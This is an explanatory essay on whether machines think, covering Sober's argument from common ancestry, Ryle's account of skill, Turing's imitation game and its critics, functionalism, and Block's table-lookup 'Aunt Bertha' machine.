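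### Sober's argument from common ancestry

An old objection to Romanes's inference from his own mind is that a single case is too small a sample to support conclusions about everyone else. Sober argues that sample size is the wrong concern. Suppose we draw coloured balls from one urn to learn about the contents of another. Even one ball may help if the urns' contents are related, but a thousand won't if they are unrelated. The question about minds is therefore whether anything connects my case with the other creature's.

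For living things, common ancestry can supply the connection. Suppose that I and a member of another species both show a behaviour B. In me the mechanism M produces it, but a different mechanism, A, could do so too. Sober's conclusion is the following inequality:

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

The fact that I have M is more probable if the other creature has M than if it has A. My having M is therefore evidence that the other creature has it too, and raises the probability that it does. Three conditions together guarantee this:

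- *Heritability:* a descendant is more likely to have a mechanism if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor did not.
- *Chance:* none of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
- *Screening-off:* once two lineages have split, they evolve independently.

The heritability condition is weaker than it may sound, because it does not require descendants to be more likely to keep a mechanism than to lose it.

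An invented example shows how the inequality works. Suppose the common ancestor already showed B and was equally likely to have used M or A. Each descendant keeps the ancestor's mechanism with probability 0.9 and otherwise has the alternative. If Other has M, the ancestor had M with probability 0.9, so the probability that I have M is:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If Other has A, the ancestor had M with probability only 0.1, and the probability that I have M is:

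0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The likelihood ratio is 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. An observer should give Other an even chance of having M before taking my own case into account, and an 82 per cent chance afterwards.

More distant relatives have had longer to change. If each descendant keeps the ancestor's mechanism with probability 0.6, the two results become 0.52 and 0.48, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.08 to 1. The inequality still holds, but the evidence is very weak. The primatologist Frans de Waal had similarly argued that simplicity favours crediting our near relatives with minds like ours. Sober shows that the evidence need not weaken with distance, but does if evolution proceeds at the same rate in different branches of the family tree. He does not claim to know how strong the evidence is in any actual case.

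The argument also works only if the two species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. If their closer relatives lack it, it probably evolved twice, so a shared mechanism is no simpler an explanation than two different ones. Sober's example is slave-making in ants, which gives us no reason to suspect that ants have a slave-owner's motives. The same applies to the hive bee, whose last common ancestor with people almost certainly built neither combs nor houses. Differences in the brain can also undermine the argument. If M depends on one physical structure in me and the other animal uses a different one, that structure might produce either M or A.

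An animal that surpasses people raises a further difficulty, because the argument starts from something both species do. Since chimpanzees are closely related to us, the argument gives some support to the idea that Ayumu and people remember numerals in similar ways. It would not support this for an ability that only Ayumu had, because there would be no known human mechanism for him to share. The people who caught up with him after practice therefore strengthened the case for a shared cause.

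Sober says that extrapolating from ourselves to computers arguably has no such justification. A person and a chess-playing computer have no common ancestor that could have passed a mechanism down to both. People built the computer to produce certain moves, but that purpose alone does not make it likely to produce them the way we do. If nothing else connects the two mechanisms, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and my having M is no evidence that the computer has it.

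Sober notes that people who don't share ancestry may still resemble each other because they had the same teacher. Babbage's engine and de Prony's workers both used the method of differences, and knowing that Babbage had borrowed it would have been good reason to expect the same procedure in both. That reason comes from the engine's history, so it would hold even if the engine were slower than a clerk. Where nobody knows of such a link, Sober thinks we can still ask whether a machine has a mind, but we have to judge from its behaviour without relying on our own case.

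## Behaviourism, Ryle and Turing's imitation game, 1913 to the 1970s

Romanes and Morgan disagreed about when to credit an animal with human thoughts, but both wanted to know what the animal was thinking. In 1913 the American psychologist John Watson proposed that psychologists give up that aim. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, he complained that experimenters who had found out what and how an animal could learn still felt obliged to describe its consciousness. He wanted psychologists to predict and control behaviour without using introspection or drawing a line between people and other animals.

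B. F. Skinner defended a similar method in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). He argued that if going without water reliably makes an animal thirsty, and thirst reliably makes it drink, an experimenter can predict the drinking from the hours without water and ignore the thirst. He did not deny that inner states exist, but thought they added nothing to this kind of analysis.

Someone who follows this method leaves the question of a shared cause unanswered. The method can also make prediction harder. Suppose one device multiplies digit by digit, and another looks up its answers in a table that ends at 999 × 999. Both have given the same answer to every problem tried so far. An observer who ignores what happens inside them has no reason to expect their results to differ at 1,000 × 1,000, but an engineer who has seen the table does.

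Behaviourism is also a view about what words mean. On this view, to call someone clever or skilful is to describe a disposition, a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances. A pane of glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would shatter if somebody did.

If skill is a disposition, two people can share a skill without sharing its inner cause. Glass and hard toffee are both brittle, although they have very different molecules. "Brittle" means only that something shatters easily, so the way they shatter is not evidence of a hidden property they share. Similarly, two chess players who would both play well in the same range of positions would share the skill of chess, whatever went on inside them, because the word "skill" would not refer to any further cause.

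### Ryle against the hidden act

The best-known account of skill along these lines is in *The Concept of Mind*, by the Oxford philosopher Ryle (1949). He mainly attacked Descartes's division of a person into a body and a separate mind, which he mocked as "the ghost in the machine". In the second chapter, he attacked a theory of skill that he thought went with it. According to this theory, an intelligent act is two acts, first considering a rule for what to do and then carrying it out, so a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook.

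Ryle's main objection is a regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of considering what to do comes before it.
2. Considering what to do is itself an act that people perform intelligently or stupidly.
3. So an intelligent act of considering needs another one before it, which needs another, without end.
4. Nobody could complete such a series, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
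5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle found the regress in two places. If a hero must consult a maxim before swimming out to a drowning man, he needs sense to pick a suitable one rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. He needs sense again to apply that general maxim to this man in this water. A soldier does not become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz's strategic principles. People also do not always have a rule to consult. Ryle observed that someone who makes good jokes usually cannot say how to make them, and that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning.

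Ryle's regress argument succeeds against the theory that every intelligent act needs another intelligent act behind it. But something inside a skilled person could still explain the skill, because the regress starts only if each inner step must itself be intelligent. A person's skill might depend on many inner steps that require no intelligence, like the movement of the lever that carried a digit in Babbage's engine.

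Ryle had a further reason for thinking that inner causes were irrelevant. A clown trips and tumbles much as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, at the right moment, and without hurting himself. Ryle held that the audience admires the tumbling itself, not a hidden performance in the clown's head that produces it. He made a similar point about a soldier who hits the bull's-eye. To find out whether this was luck or skill, we look at his other shots, whether he still hits the target when the wind rises, and the advice he gives his neighbour. Ryle wrote that "our inquiry is not into causes" but into what the soldier is able and likely to do.

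This describes well how instructors judge soldiers, and it also applies to excellent performances. In another of Ryle's examples, a drunkard playing chess makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The move is as good as a master's, but the spectators put it down to luck because most of his other moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position. A single excellent performance is weak evidence of skill, and even weaker evidence of a mind that outdoes ours.

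But deciding whether the soldier can shoot does not explain why he can. Glass is brittle because of the way its atoms hold together, and a physicist can study this without misunderstanding the word "brittle". Similarly, two soldiers who shoot equally well might aim by different methods. On Ryle's account they have the same skill, but finding out whether they exercise it in the same way takes further investigation.

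In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), the philosopher Mays raised a different difficulty for behaviourism about meaning, taken from C. I. Lewis. Physicists could discover that middle C is a certain number of vibrations per second only because people could already recognise the note by ear. Likewise, he argued, people could discover that anger goes with certain patterns of behaviour only if they could already recognise anger apart from them. Mays added that the connection is much looser for anger than for the note, since nobody can list the behaviour that goes with anger. Ryle would have agreed that no list is possible, because he thought that most mental words cover an unlimited variety of conduct, but he would have denied that people learn to recognise anger by looking inward first.

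### The clock and the circus seal

Ryle did not think that doing something well was enough for intelligence. A clock may tell the right time and a trained seal may perform its act without a mistake, but nobody calls either intelligent. We keep that word, he wrote, for the people who regulated the clock and trained the seal. Descartes had used the clock to show that a thing can outdo us without a mind, whereas Ryle used it to distinguish merely meeting a standard from applying it, writing that "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them".

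A person who applies a standard is ready to detect and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to learn from other people's examples. Ryle contrasted walking along a pavement, which adults do without minding their steps, with crossing icy rocks in the dark, where a mountaineer tests each foothold and learns as he goes. He thought people acquire mere habits by drill and intelligent skills by training, which includes drill but also develops the pupil's own judgement. In one of his examples, two boys give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, but one has worked it out and the other answers by rote while thinking about cricket.

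The boys give the same answer, but the difference between them might show in what they do next. The boy who calculated could probably go on to a harder problem, spot a mistake in someone else's working, or say why the answer cannot end in a 3. Ryle's criterion therefore requires more behaviour than the flawless performance, but it seems to require only behaviour.

A clock might meet this standard. Some modern clocks pick up a radio signal every night and reset themselves, so they detect a lapse and correct it. Such a clock does not learn, because it will have drifted just as far by the following night. But an engineer could build one that measured how much it gained each day and slowed itself down to match. This clock would detect its errors, correct them and keep better time as a result, yet few people would call it intelligent.

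Ryle could answer that the clock's corrections are all of one kind. He thought that a skill shows itself in an indefinite variety of ways, and compared it to the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, which Jane Austen had to show in many different actions, words and feelings. The marksman allows for wind, explains his misses and helps his neighbour, whereas the clock only adjusts its rate. This is a fair answer, but it makes the difference between satisfying a standard and applying one a matter of range, and Ryle gives no way to decide how much range is enough. If a machine had the whole range, he would have no grounds for refusing to call it "intelligent", however strange its workings were.

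In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a machine that learns from punishment and reward signals. Whatever it did just before a punishment signal becomes less likely to happen again, and whatever it did just before a reward signal becomes more likely. Turing reported that he had taught one such machine a few things, though by too unorthodox a method for the experiment to count as a real success. He also pointed out that these definitions of reward and punishment do not assume that the machine feels anything. A creature could therefore learn from its mistakes, as Ryle's criterion requires, whether or not it feels anything.

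### The rules of the imitation game

Turing's article begins with the question of whether machines can think. He replaced it with a question about a party game because he did not want to settle it by surveying how people use the words. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. They communicate by typed messages. A tries to make C choose wrongly and may lie about, for instance, the length of his hair. B tries to help C. She can insist that she is the woman, but this helps little because A can do the same.

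Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took A's part, and whether C would be wrong as often as when a man played it. Later in the article he described the game with a man in B's place. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts three versions of the game in his writings. In the version most people now call the Turing test, a machine and a person of either sex each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

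In *Turing Test*, their survey of the first fifty years of debate, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman suggest a reason for the woman in Turing's original game. The man and the machine both pretend to be a woman, so Turing could compare how well two impostors do at the same imitation, instead of comparing an impostor with the real thing. Turing does not give this reason himself, but it explains why he measured the machine against the man's rate of success.

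Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often mistake this prediction for the rule. Suppose that men who pose as women deceive interrogators in 40 games out of 100. A machine that deceived them in 30 would fulfil the prediction but still do worse than the men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly says that the length of the conversation and the passing rate can change without changing the test.

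Goncalves (2020) argues that Turing can only have meant the game as a thought experiment. Turing did write that he was asking about imaginable computers, not those of his day. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and carrying out the experiment, so he seems to have thought somebody might one day actually play the game.

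### Why the machine must do its sums badly

A machine can give itself away in the imitation game by performing too well. Turing said that he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Limiting the game to conversation was supposed to make such differences irrelevant, but the machine keeps its large advantage in arithmetic. An interrogator could identify a computer by setting it a few problems, because it would answer them too quickly and too well. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would not try to give the right answers. It would make deliberate mistakes "calculated to confuse the interrogator".

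In one of Turing's specimen questions, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A person who forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds would get this same wrong answer. Turing did not comment on the mistake or say whether the player was a person or a machine.

Superior performance therefore counts against the machine in this game, for the same reason that a thousand correct multiplications counted against a person on the end of the wire. Errors would otherwise be the best evidence of the procedure a device uses, but deliberate mistakes weaken that evidence. An observer who found that a device made more errors in sums with more carrying would normally suspect that it carried digits as people do. Turing's machine could add correctly in binary and then subtract 100 from the answer. To make its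 mistakes convincing, it would need some record of which mistakes people make, and so it would contain a description of the human procedure without using it to add.

Some commentators call this cheating. Saygin and colleagues prefer to call it deception, since everyone in A's position is supposed to deceive, and they point out that a programmer could remove the false errors after the game. Turing also thought that special coaching might be unnecessary. A machine educated somewhat like a child would probably make mistakes of its own, because learned processes are never completely certain. These mistakes would be better evidence of how the machine worked than errors a programmer had put in.

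Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a fault in the apparatus, such as a slipping wheel. An error of conclusion is a false statement by a machine that is working properly, for instance because its method of generalising from experience is sometimes wrong. Poe had missed this distinction when he assumed that a chess machine that never malfunctioned would never lose.

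The game would be just as unfair to a man who tried to pass himself off as a computer. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing therefore raised what he called a very strong objection to his own test, that machines might fail it because they do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

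The reply makes the test one-sided, because failing it shows nothing about whether a machine thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. The encyclopedia also reads Turing as claiming that a machine that passes probably has the kind of intelligence we have. If this means that the machine gets its answers the way we do, it goes further than Turing did. He allowed that very different processes might count as thinking, and he gave no argument that only the human process could win the game.

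Turing described one case in which a computer shares a human procedure. He introduced digital computers as machines that carry out what a human clerk could do by following fixed rules. He thought it unimportant that computers and nerves both use electricity, since Babbage had planned an entirely mechanical computer, and he recommended looking for similarities of function instead. To make a computer imitate a clerk, a programmer asks the clerk how he does the work and turns the answer into instructions. She therefore knows that the procedure is the same, but an interrogator who saw only the typed results would not.

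Turing gave an example of how little one can learn by observing behaviour. He had put a small programme on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. When someone typed in a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to use these replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried. He used the example to show that people might obey laws that nobody has found. It also shows that an observer can have a complete record of behaviour and still not know its fairly simple internal cause.

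### What would success show?

Philosophers have read the test in at least three ways. On the behaviourist reading, thinking consists in doing well in the game, or at least Turing proposed to use the word that way. French, in *The Turing Test*, calls the test an "operational definition of thinking", which means a definition by a testing procedure, and Mays read it similarly. If they are right, a machine that passes has everything the word "thinking" covers, and it makes no sense to ask whether it also has the cause of thinking.

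Turing's text does not fit this reading well. He wrote that he would replace the question of whether machines can think rather than define thinking, and he allowed that a machine might think and still fail the imitation game. He also granted that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but said nobody had to solve the mystery before answering his question about machines. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he repeated that he did not want to define thinking.

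James Moor argued in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976) that passing the test would be good inductive evidence that a machine thinks, much as other people's conversation is good evidence that they do. Such evidence can mislead. Investigators could look inside a machine that passed and decide that it doesn't think, which would be impossible if thinking were defined as passing the test.

In 1978 Douglas Stalker objected that the machine's programme, physical structure and surroundings explained its behaviour better than Moor's appeal to thought did. Moor replied that one explanation does not exclude the other. He was right that the two can be compatible, as Marr's levels show. A cash register adds, even though its wheels and wires explain everything it does. But if the programme played back recorded answers, discovering this would undermine the claim that the machine had thought of them.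 Whether the two explanations conflict depends on the programme, which the interrogator has not seen.

Diane Proudfoot defends the response-dependent reading in *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013). A property is response-dependent if having it depends partly on how observers react under suitable conditions. Colour is the usual example, because one could say that a thing is blue if it looks blue to normal people in good light. Proudfoot thinks Turing regarded intelligence similarly, with the game supplying the suitable conditions. Her main evidence is his 1948 report on intelligent machinery, where he called intelligence an emotional concept and said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

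Blue paint and a clear sky are both blue, although the paint absorbs the other colours and the air scatters blue light more strongly. If intelligence is like colour in this way, a person and a machine might both be intelligent for different reasons, and the interrogator's verdict would not be a guess that someone could check by looking inside them.

On this reading, a machine could stop being intelligent when an engineer explained it, which would be strange. Turing noticed this consequence. He wrote in the same report that two people might disagree about whether a machine was intelligent because one of them had worked out the rules of its behaviour. In the 1950 article he remarked that people who are told how a machine could do something tend to think the method "really rather base". Proudfoot can reply that the engineer is no longer judging in suitable conditions, as someone in dark glasses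 is no longer a good judge of colour. But dark glasses hide something from the wearer, while the engineer knows more about the machine than the interrogator does.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Mays's pin

Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, had stated the objection from causes in a 1949 lecture, the year before Turing's article. He would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a chance arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written the work. Even a machine that wrote better sonnets than Shakespeare's would not satisfy him if it produced them in some other way.

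Turing replied that on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would apply to people, so each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. He expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than that conclusion. He also described an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner suggests comparing the loved one to a winter's day instead of a summer's day, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

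Mays, who also taught at Manchester, thought the charge about doubting other minds was mistaken. Someone can hold that he knows his own thoughts directly and still have good indirect evidence of other people's. Mays took Jefferson to be making a causal claim, that poets write because of what they think and feel. If a machine writes a sonnet, that doesn't show that thoughts and feelings produced it. It might have come from a bank of relays, or from monkeys at typewriters. Similarly, a man can pick the winner of the Derby without studying the form, by sticking a pin in the newspaper.

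The pin is a poor comparison for a long conversation, because a man might pick one winner with a pin but would not do so every year. The monkeys are an even poorer comparison, since the probability of typing one particular forty-character reply at random on a keyboard of 27 keys is less than one in 10^57. Turing's oral examination rules out chance, and it also rules out a simple recording, because the examiner can ask about something that nobody foresaw. The bank of relays, the possibility that Jefferson and Mays cared about, remains open.

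Turing's comparison with other people does not show that conversation is enough evidence of thought in a machine either. We judge other people partly by their conversation, but we also know that they have brains like ours and share our ancestry. Sober's argument from common ancestry gives this knowledge some weight as evidence, and no similar argument supports attributing thought to a machine. A person can therefore consistently accept a sonnet as evidence of feeling in a neighbour and ask for more evidence from a computer. However, Jefferson and Mays did not say what further evidence would show that a machine's thoughts had caused its sonnet, and without knowing this, no one could tell whether a machine had met their demand.

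Mays had a better example in a logic machine, which lists every possible combination of true and false statements and strikes out those that the premises exclude. Given the premises of Chrysippus's dog, it would start with eight combinations, since the quarry either took or did not take each of three roads. The premise that the quarry took at least one road removes one combination, the premise that it did not take the first removes four more, and the premise that it did not take the second removes another two. In the remaining combination, the quarry took the third road. Mays called this mere classification and sorting, without any insight.

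He added that engineers could build a machine to do intelligence tests much faster than children do, but that nobody would seriously call it intelligent. He wrote, "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it". This reply to the argument from excellence is hard to fault, since the speed of the answers does not show how the machine reached them. But Mays assumed that he already knew how people reach theirs. Someone who works through the eight combinations with a pencil uses exactly the machine's procedure, and Mays did not explain insight in a way that would let anyone test for it in a child.

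### Gunderson's rocks and the steam drill

The American philosopher Keith Gunderson made the point about causes with a parody in *The Imitation Game* (1964). In his version, the interrogator puts a foot through an opening in a wall, someone on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator has to say whether it was a man or a woman. Gunderson then replaced the man with a box of rocks and an electric eye. When the foot appears, the box drops a rock on it. The interrogator might be wrong as often as before, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people in any interesting sense, because the rock has nothing in common with a human foot except the result it produces.

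Gunderson's other example is a machine that outperformed people, the steam drill. In the American folk song, John Henry races one to cut a railway tunnel, wins, and dies of the effort. Gunderson observed that steam drills eventually replaced men like him. He said this proved that digging tunnels does not take muscles, not that the drill had muscles. Gunderson used the drill to make the same point that Descartes made with the clock, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names him as one of the first to connect Turing with Descartes.

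The comparison works because anyone can open a steam drill and see that it has no muscles. Since we already know this, the drill's success in the tunnel shows us that tunnelling does not require them. But people dispute whether a machine that talks well is thinking. A critic who says that the machine merely proves that conversation does not take thought has assumed that it does not think. Gunderson's example refutes the inference from success to a shared cause, but it does not support inferring from a machine's success that the machine lacks thought.

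He also complained that the game tests only one thing. His illustration was a salesman who advertises an all-purpose vacuum cleaner and then shows only that it picks up dust. Thinking people do much more than answer questions, so doing well at the game does not show that a machine can think in general.

Turing's defenders can reply that conversation involves many tasks, while stepping on a toe is only one. The interrogator in Gunderson's game gets a single sensation and cannot follow it up. In Turing's game, the interrogator chooses each question based on the last answer and can ask about nearly every field of human activity. Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. A device built for one purpose, such as the rock box or the drill, would fail at once. This is roughly why Descartes had trusted language as a test, and why success in conversation is much stronger evidence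 than success at a single task. However, a machine that found every reply in an enormous stored list would also pass.

Turing's sample exchanges also show that a gap in a player's abilities does not necessarily count against it. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the player declines and says that it never could write poetry, as many people would. An interrogator who counted failures, as Descartes did with animals, would also mistake many human players for machines.

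Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing truths about it limits the reply. He wrote that a boy who can recite the rules of chess but cannot make the right moves does not know how to play. He also wrote that a foreign scholar may master the theory of English grammar and speak worse than an English child. Typed conversation can test both skills fully, because players can type chess moves and sentences. It can test skills that people exercise with their hands and eyes only through what the player says about them. A machine that had never fired a shot but gave good advice about wind and range would show one of Ryle's signs of marksmanship.

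## Functionalism and machines that behave alike for different reasons, 1956–2007

On Ryle's account, two soldiers who would shoot equally well in all conditions have the same skill, whatever goes on inside them. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed functionalism, a theory that includes inner states without specifying what they are made of. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, the behaviour it leads to, and its effects on other mental states. Injury typically causes pain, for example, and pain causes wincing, worry and a wish to make it stop. On this view, any state that plays this role in a creature is pain, even if it is made of something entirely different from pain in humans.

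### The states in between

Putnam took the idea from the theory of computing, in which a table can define a machine's states completely. Suppose a ticket costs two coins and the machine that sells it works like this:

| State | What happens when a coin goes in | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing comes out | B |
| B | A ticket comes out | A |

The table defines state B without reference to any material. The machine enters B when it receives a coin in state A, and a second coin produces a ticket and returns the machine to A. In one machine B might be a lever resting on a peg, and in another an electric charge. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different physical structures can produce the same functional state.

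In a 1967 paper, Putnam used multiple realisation against the view that pain is a certain state of the brain. He argued that for this view to be true, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical state whenever they feel pain, and only then. He thought this unlikely. If even one mental state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in an octopus and a mammal, the general claim that mental states are brain states would be false.

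Block and Fodor distinguished the claim that each particular pain is a physical event from the stronger claim that pain in general is one physical kind. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because an octopus's pain and a person's could both be physical events, but of different kinds.

Functionalists agree with behaviourists that the material does not matter, but they disagree about the states between input and output. A second ticket machine could have four states, moving on by one state with each coin and releasing a ticket on the second and fourth coins. For any series of coins, it does what the first machine does. A behaviourist therefore finds no difference between the machines, but a functionalist finds that their states are arranged differently. The difference would show if something broke. If the fourth state stopped releasing tickets, every second customer would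 get nothing, but the same fault in state B of the first machine would affect everyone.

What a mental state leads a person to do depends on their other mental states. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block recounts an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach about someone who wants an ice cream. She will take a cone she is offered only if she knows what it is and does not care more about something else, such as not having to return the favour. So nobody can define her desire by her behaviour alone. Putnam went further and imagined a community of people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it.

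The same outward movements can also have different mental causes. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block observes that movements that would be throwing if they had one mental cause might be a dance to get rid of ants if they had another.

### Two ways to sort cards

Jerry Fodor applied this distinction to the explanation of behaviour in *Psychological Explanation* (1968). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. For example, two systems that always sort numbered cards into the same order, but by different procedures, are only weakly equivalent.

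Suppose the cards are 7, 2, 9 and 4. One person looks through them for the lowest, comparing each card with the lowest she has seen so far. She lays down the 2, then does the same with the remaining cards. She makes three comparisons, then two, then one, for a total of six.

Another person splits the cards into pairs and sorts each pair, which takes two comparisons and gives (2, 7) and (4, 9). He then merges the pairs by repeatedly comparing their first remaining cards and taking the lower. He compares 2 with 4, 7 with 4, and 7 with 9, so merging takes three comparisons, for a total of five. With more cards, he would merge the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on.

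Both people end with 2, 4, 7, 9, and the difference between five and six comparisons would be hard to detect. It grows with the number of cards:

| Number of cards | Comparisons when repeatedly finding the lowest | Most comparisons needed when merging |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 9,217 |

For *n* cards, the first method takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. When *n* is a power of two, merging takes at most *n* log₂ *n* − *n* + 1. For long lists, doubling the number of cards roughly quadruples the work of the first method but only slightly more than doubles that of merging. An observer who saw only the sorted cards and a clock could therefore tell the two methods apart.

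Errors can show that the two people use different methods, even on the original four cards. Suppose both wrongly judge the 9 to be lower than the 4 whenever they compare the two. The first person still gets the right order, because her method never compares those cards on this list. The second person puts the 9 before the 4 at the start and ends with 2, 7, 9, 4.

Another test is to ask what each person knows partway through. After ten comparisons on eight cards, someone using the first method knows the lowest card and is still looking for the next lowest. Someone merging may have two sorted groups of four and not yet know which card is lowest.

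Timing can mislead here too. Someone sorting sticks by length could stand them all on a table and see at once which is the tallest. Her time would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of sticks, even though she was following the first method. Zenon Pylyshyn therefore defined strong equivalence more strictly in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). On his definition, two systems are strongly equivalent only if they build the same procedure out of the same basic operations, which he called their functional architecture.

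### Thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, collected intermediate reports from people solving problems. They asked people to say whatever came to mind as they worked, and then wrote programs meant to go through the same steps in the same order. One of the puzzles in their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) is an addition in which each letter stands for a different digit:

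DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5

A solver might begin with the right-hand column. Since 5 + 5 is 10, T must be 0, with 1 to carry. The next column adds L, L and the carried 1, so R must be odd. In the left-hand column, 5 + G gives R with nothing to carry, so R must also be greater than 5, which leaves 7 or 9.

A program could instead try every way of assigning the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. There are only 362,880 ways, few for a computer, and the program would find the same solution, 526485 + 197485 = 723970. But it would not establish at any stage that R is odd. If a person says "R has to be odd" before she knows what R is, that is evidence that she isn't using the program's method.

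Such reports are not conclusive. Shukla could not explain how he multiplies. A programmer could also make the exhaustive program print a remark about odd numbers that played no part in its search, much as Turing suggested adding deliberate mistakes to a machine's arithmetic. A report is better evidence when it fits the rest of the performance. For example, someone who has really concluded that R is odd should stop trying even digits for it.

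### Aunt Bertha in a table

Putnam's imaginary people show that someone can be in pain without behaving as if she were, and a good actor can pretend to be in pain. Block observed that intelligence seems harder to fake, because pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to take intelligence. A behaviourist could therefore accept Putnam's examples and still say that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people typed would be intelligent.

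Block answered with an imaginary machine. A typist can produce only a limited number of characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

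*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces the idea to a 1956 preface by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who noted that a machine with a "suitable dictionary" of stored replies would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not our ordinary concept of it. Block later worked out the case in detail and concluded that his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". He held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, a view he called psychologism.

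A mind could still be intelligent without using the human procedure. Block imagined meeting Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps people draw conclusions directly from English sentences, whereas Martians first translate them into a logical notation. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His argument excludes at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, but does not settle how many others there are.

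Block wrote that all the intelligence his machine shows belongs to its programmers. He gave a similar example in which a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He is certain to score one point out of two, which most good players could not do, but all the chess skill is his opponents'. An organiser could expose him by making him play one game at a time.

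The table machine is unintelligent because it only matches strings of characters, not because its skill is borrowed from its programmers. In a footnote, Block added that it would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He said that it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he could not say much about what this richness is. He compared himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive. Such a person can be sure that paper clips are not alive without having a better definition.

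This is a fair defence against behaviourists, because a single counterexample refutes their definition. It is less helpful for judging a machine that does something between searching a list and thinking as people do.

### What the table would have to contain

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would have to cover 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but an interrogator may type gibberish, and the machine needs a sensible reply to it. Block considered a lower estimate that counted only meaningful sentences, and it still gave 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. He did not think the size mattered, because a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

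In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist McDermott (2013) thinks that philosophers have accepted the example without considering what the table would have to contain. Aunt Bertha, whom the machine imitates, would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and the interrogator might notice if the machine answered both equally fast. McDermott therefore has the table store a time for every character of every reply, as well as the words.

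This requirement strengthens the example because the table would also hold Aunt Bertha's pauses and mistakes, and whatever she would say if asked how she had reached an answer. Timing, errors and intermediate reports help to distinguish two ways of sorting cards, but during the hour they would not distinguish Aunt Bertha from a complete record of what she would do.

McDermott also insists that the table must be exhaustive. Suppose the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what his name is. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A programmer could save an enormous amount of space by storing the name once and inserting it where needed, but then the machine would have a part that keeps track of who is speaking, and would be doing more than looking up replies. Block had suggested that many such tricks might shrink the machine without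 making it any cleverer. McDermott replies that nobody has found a set of tricks that comes close to working, and that looking for one is research in artificial intelligence.

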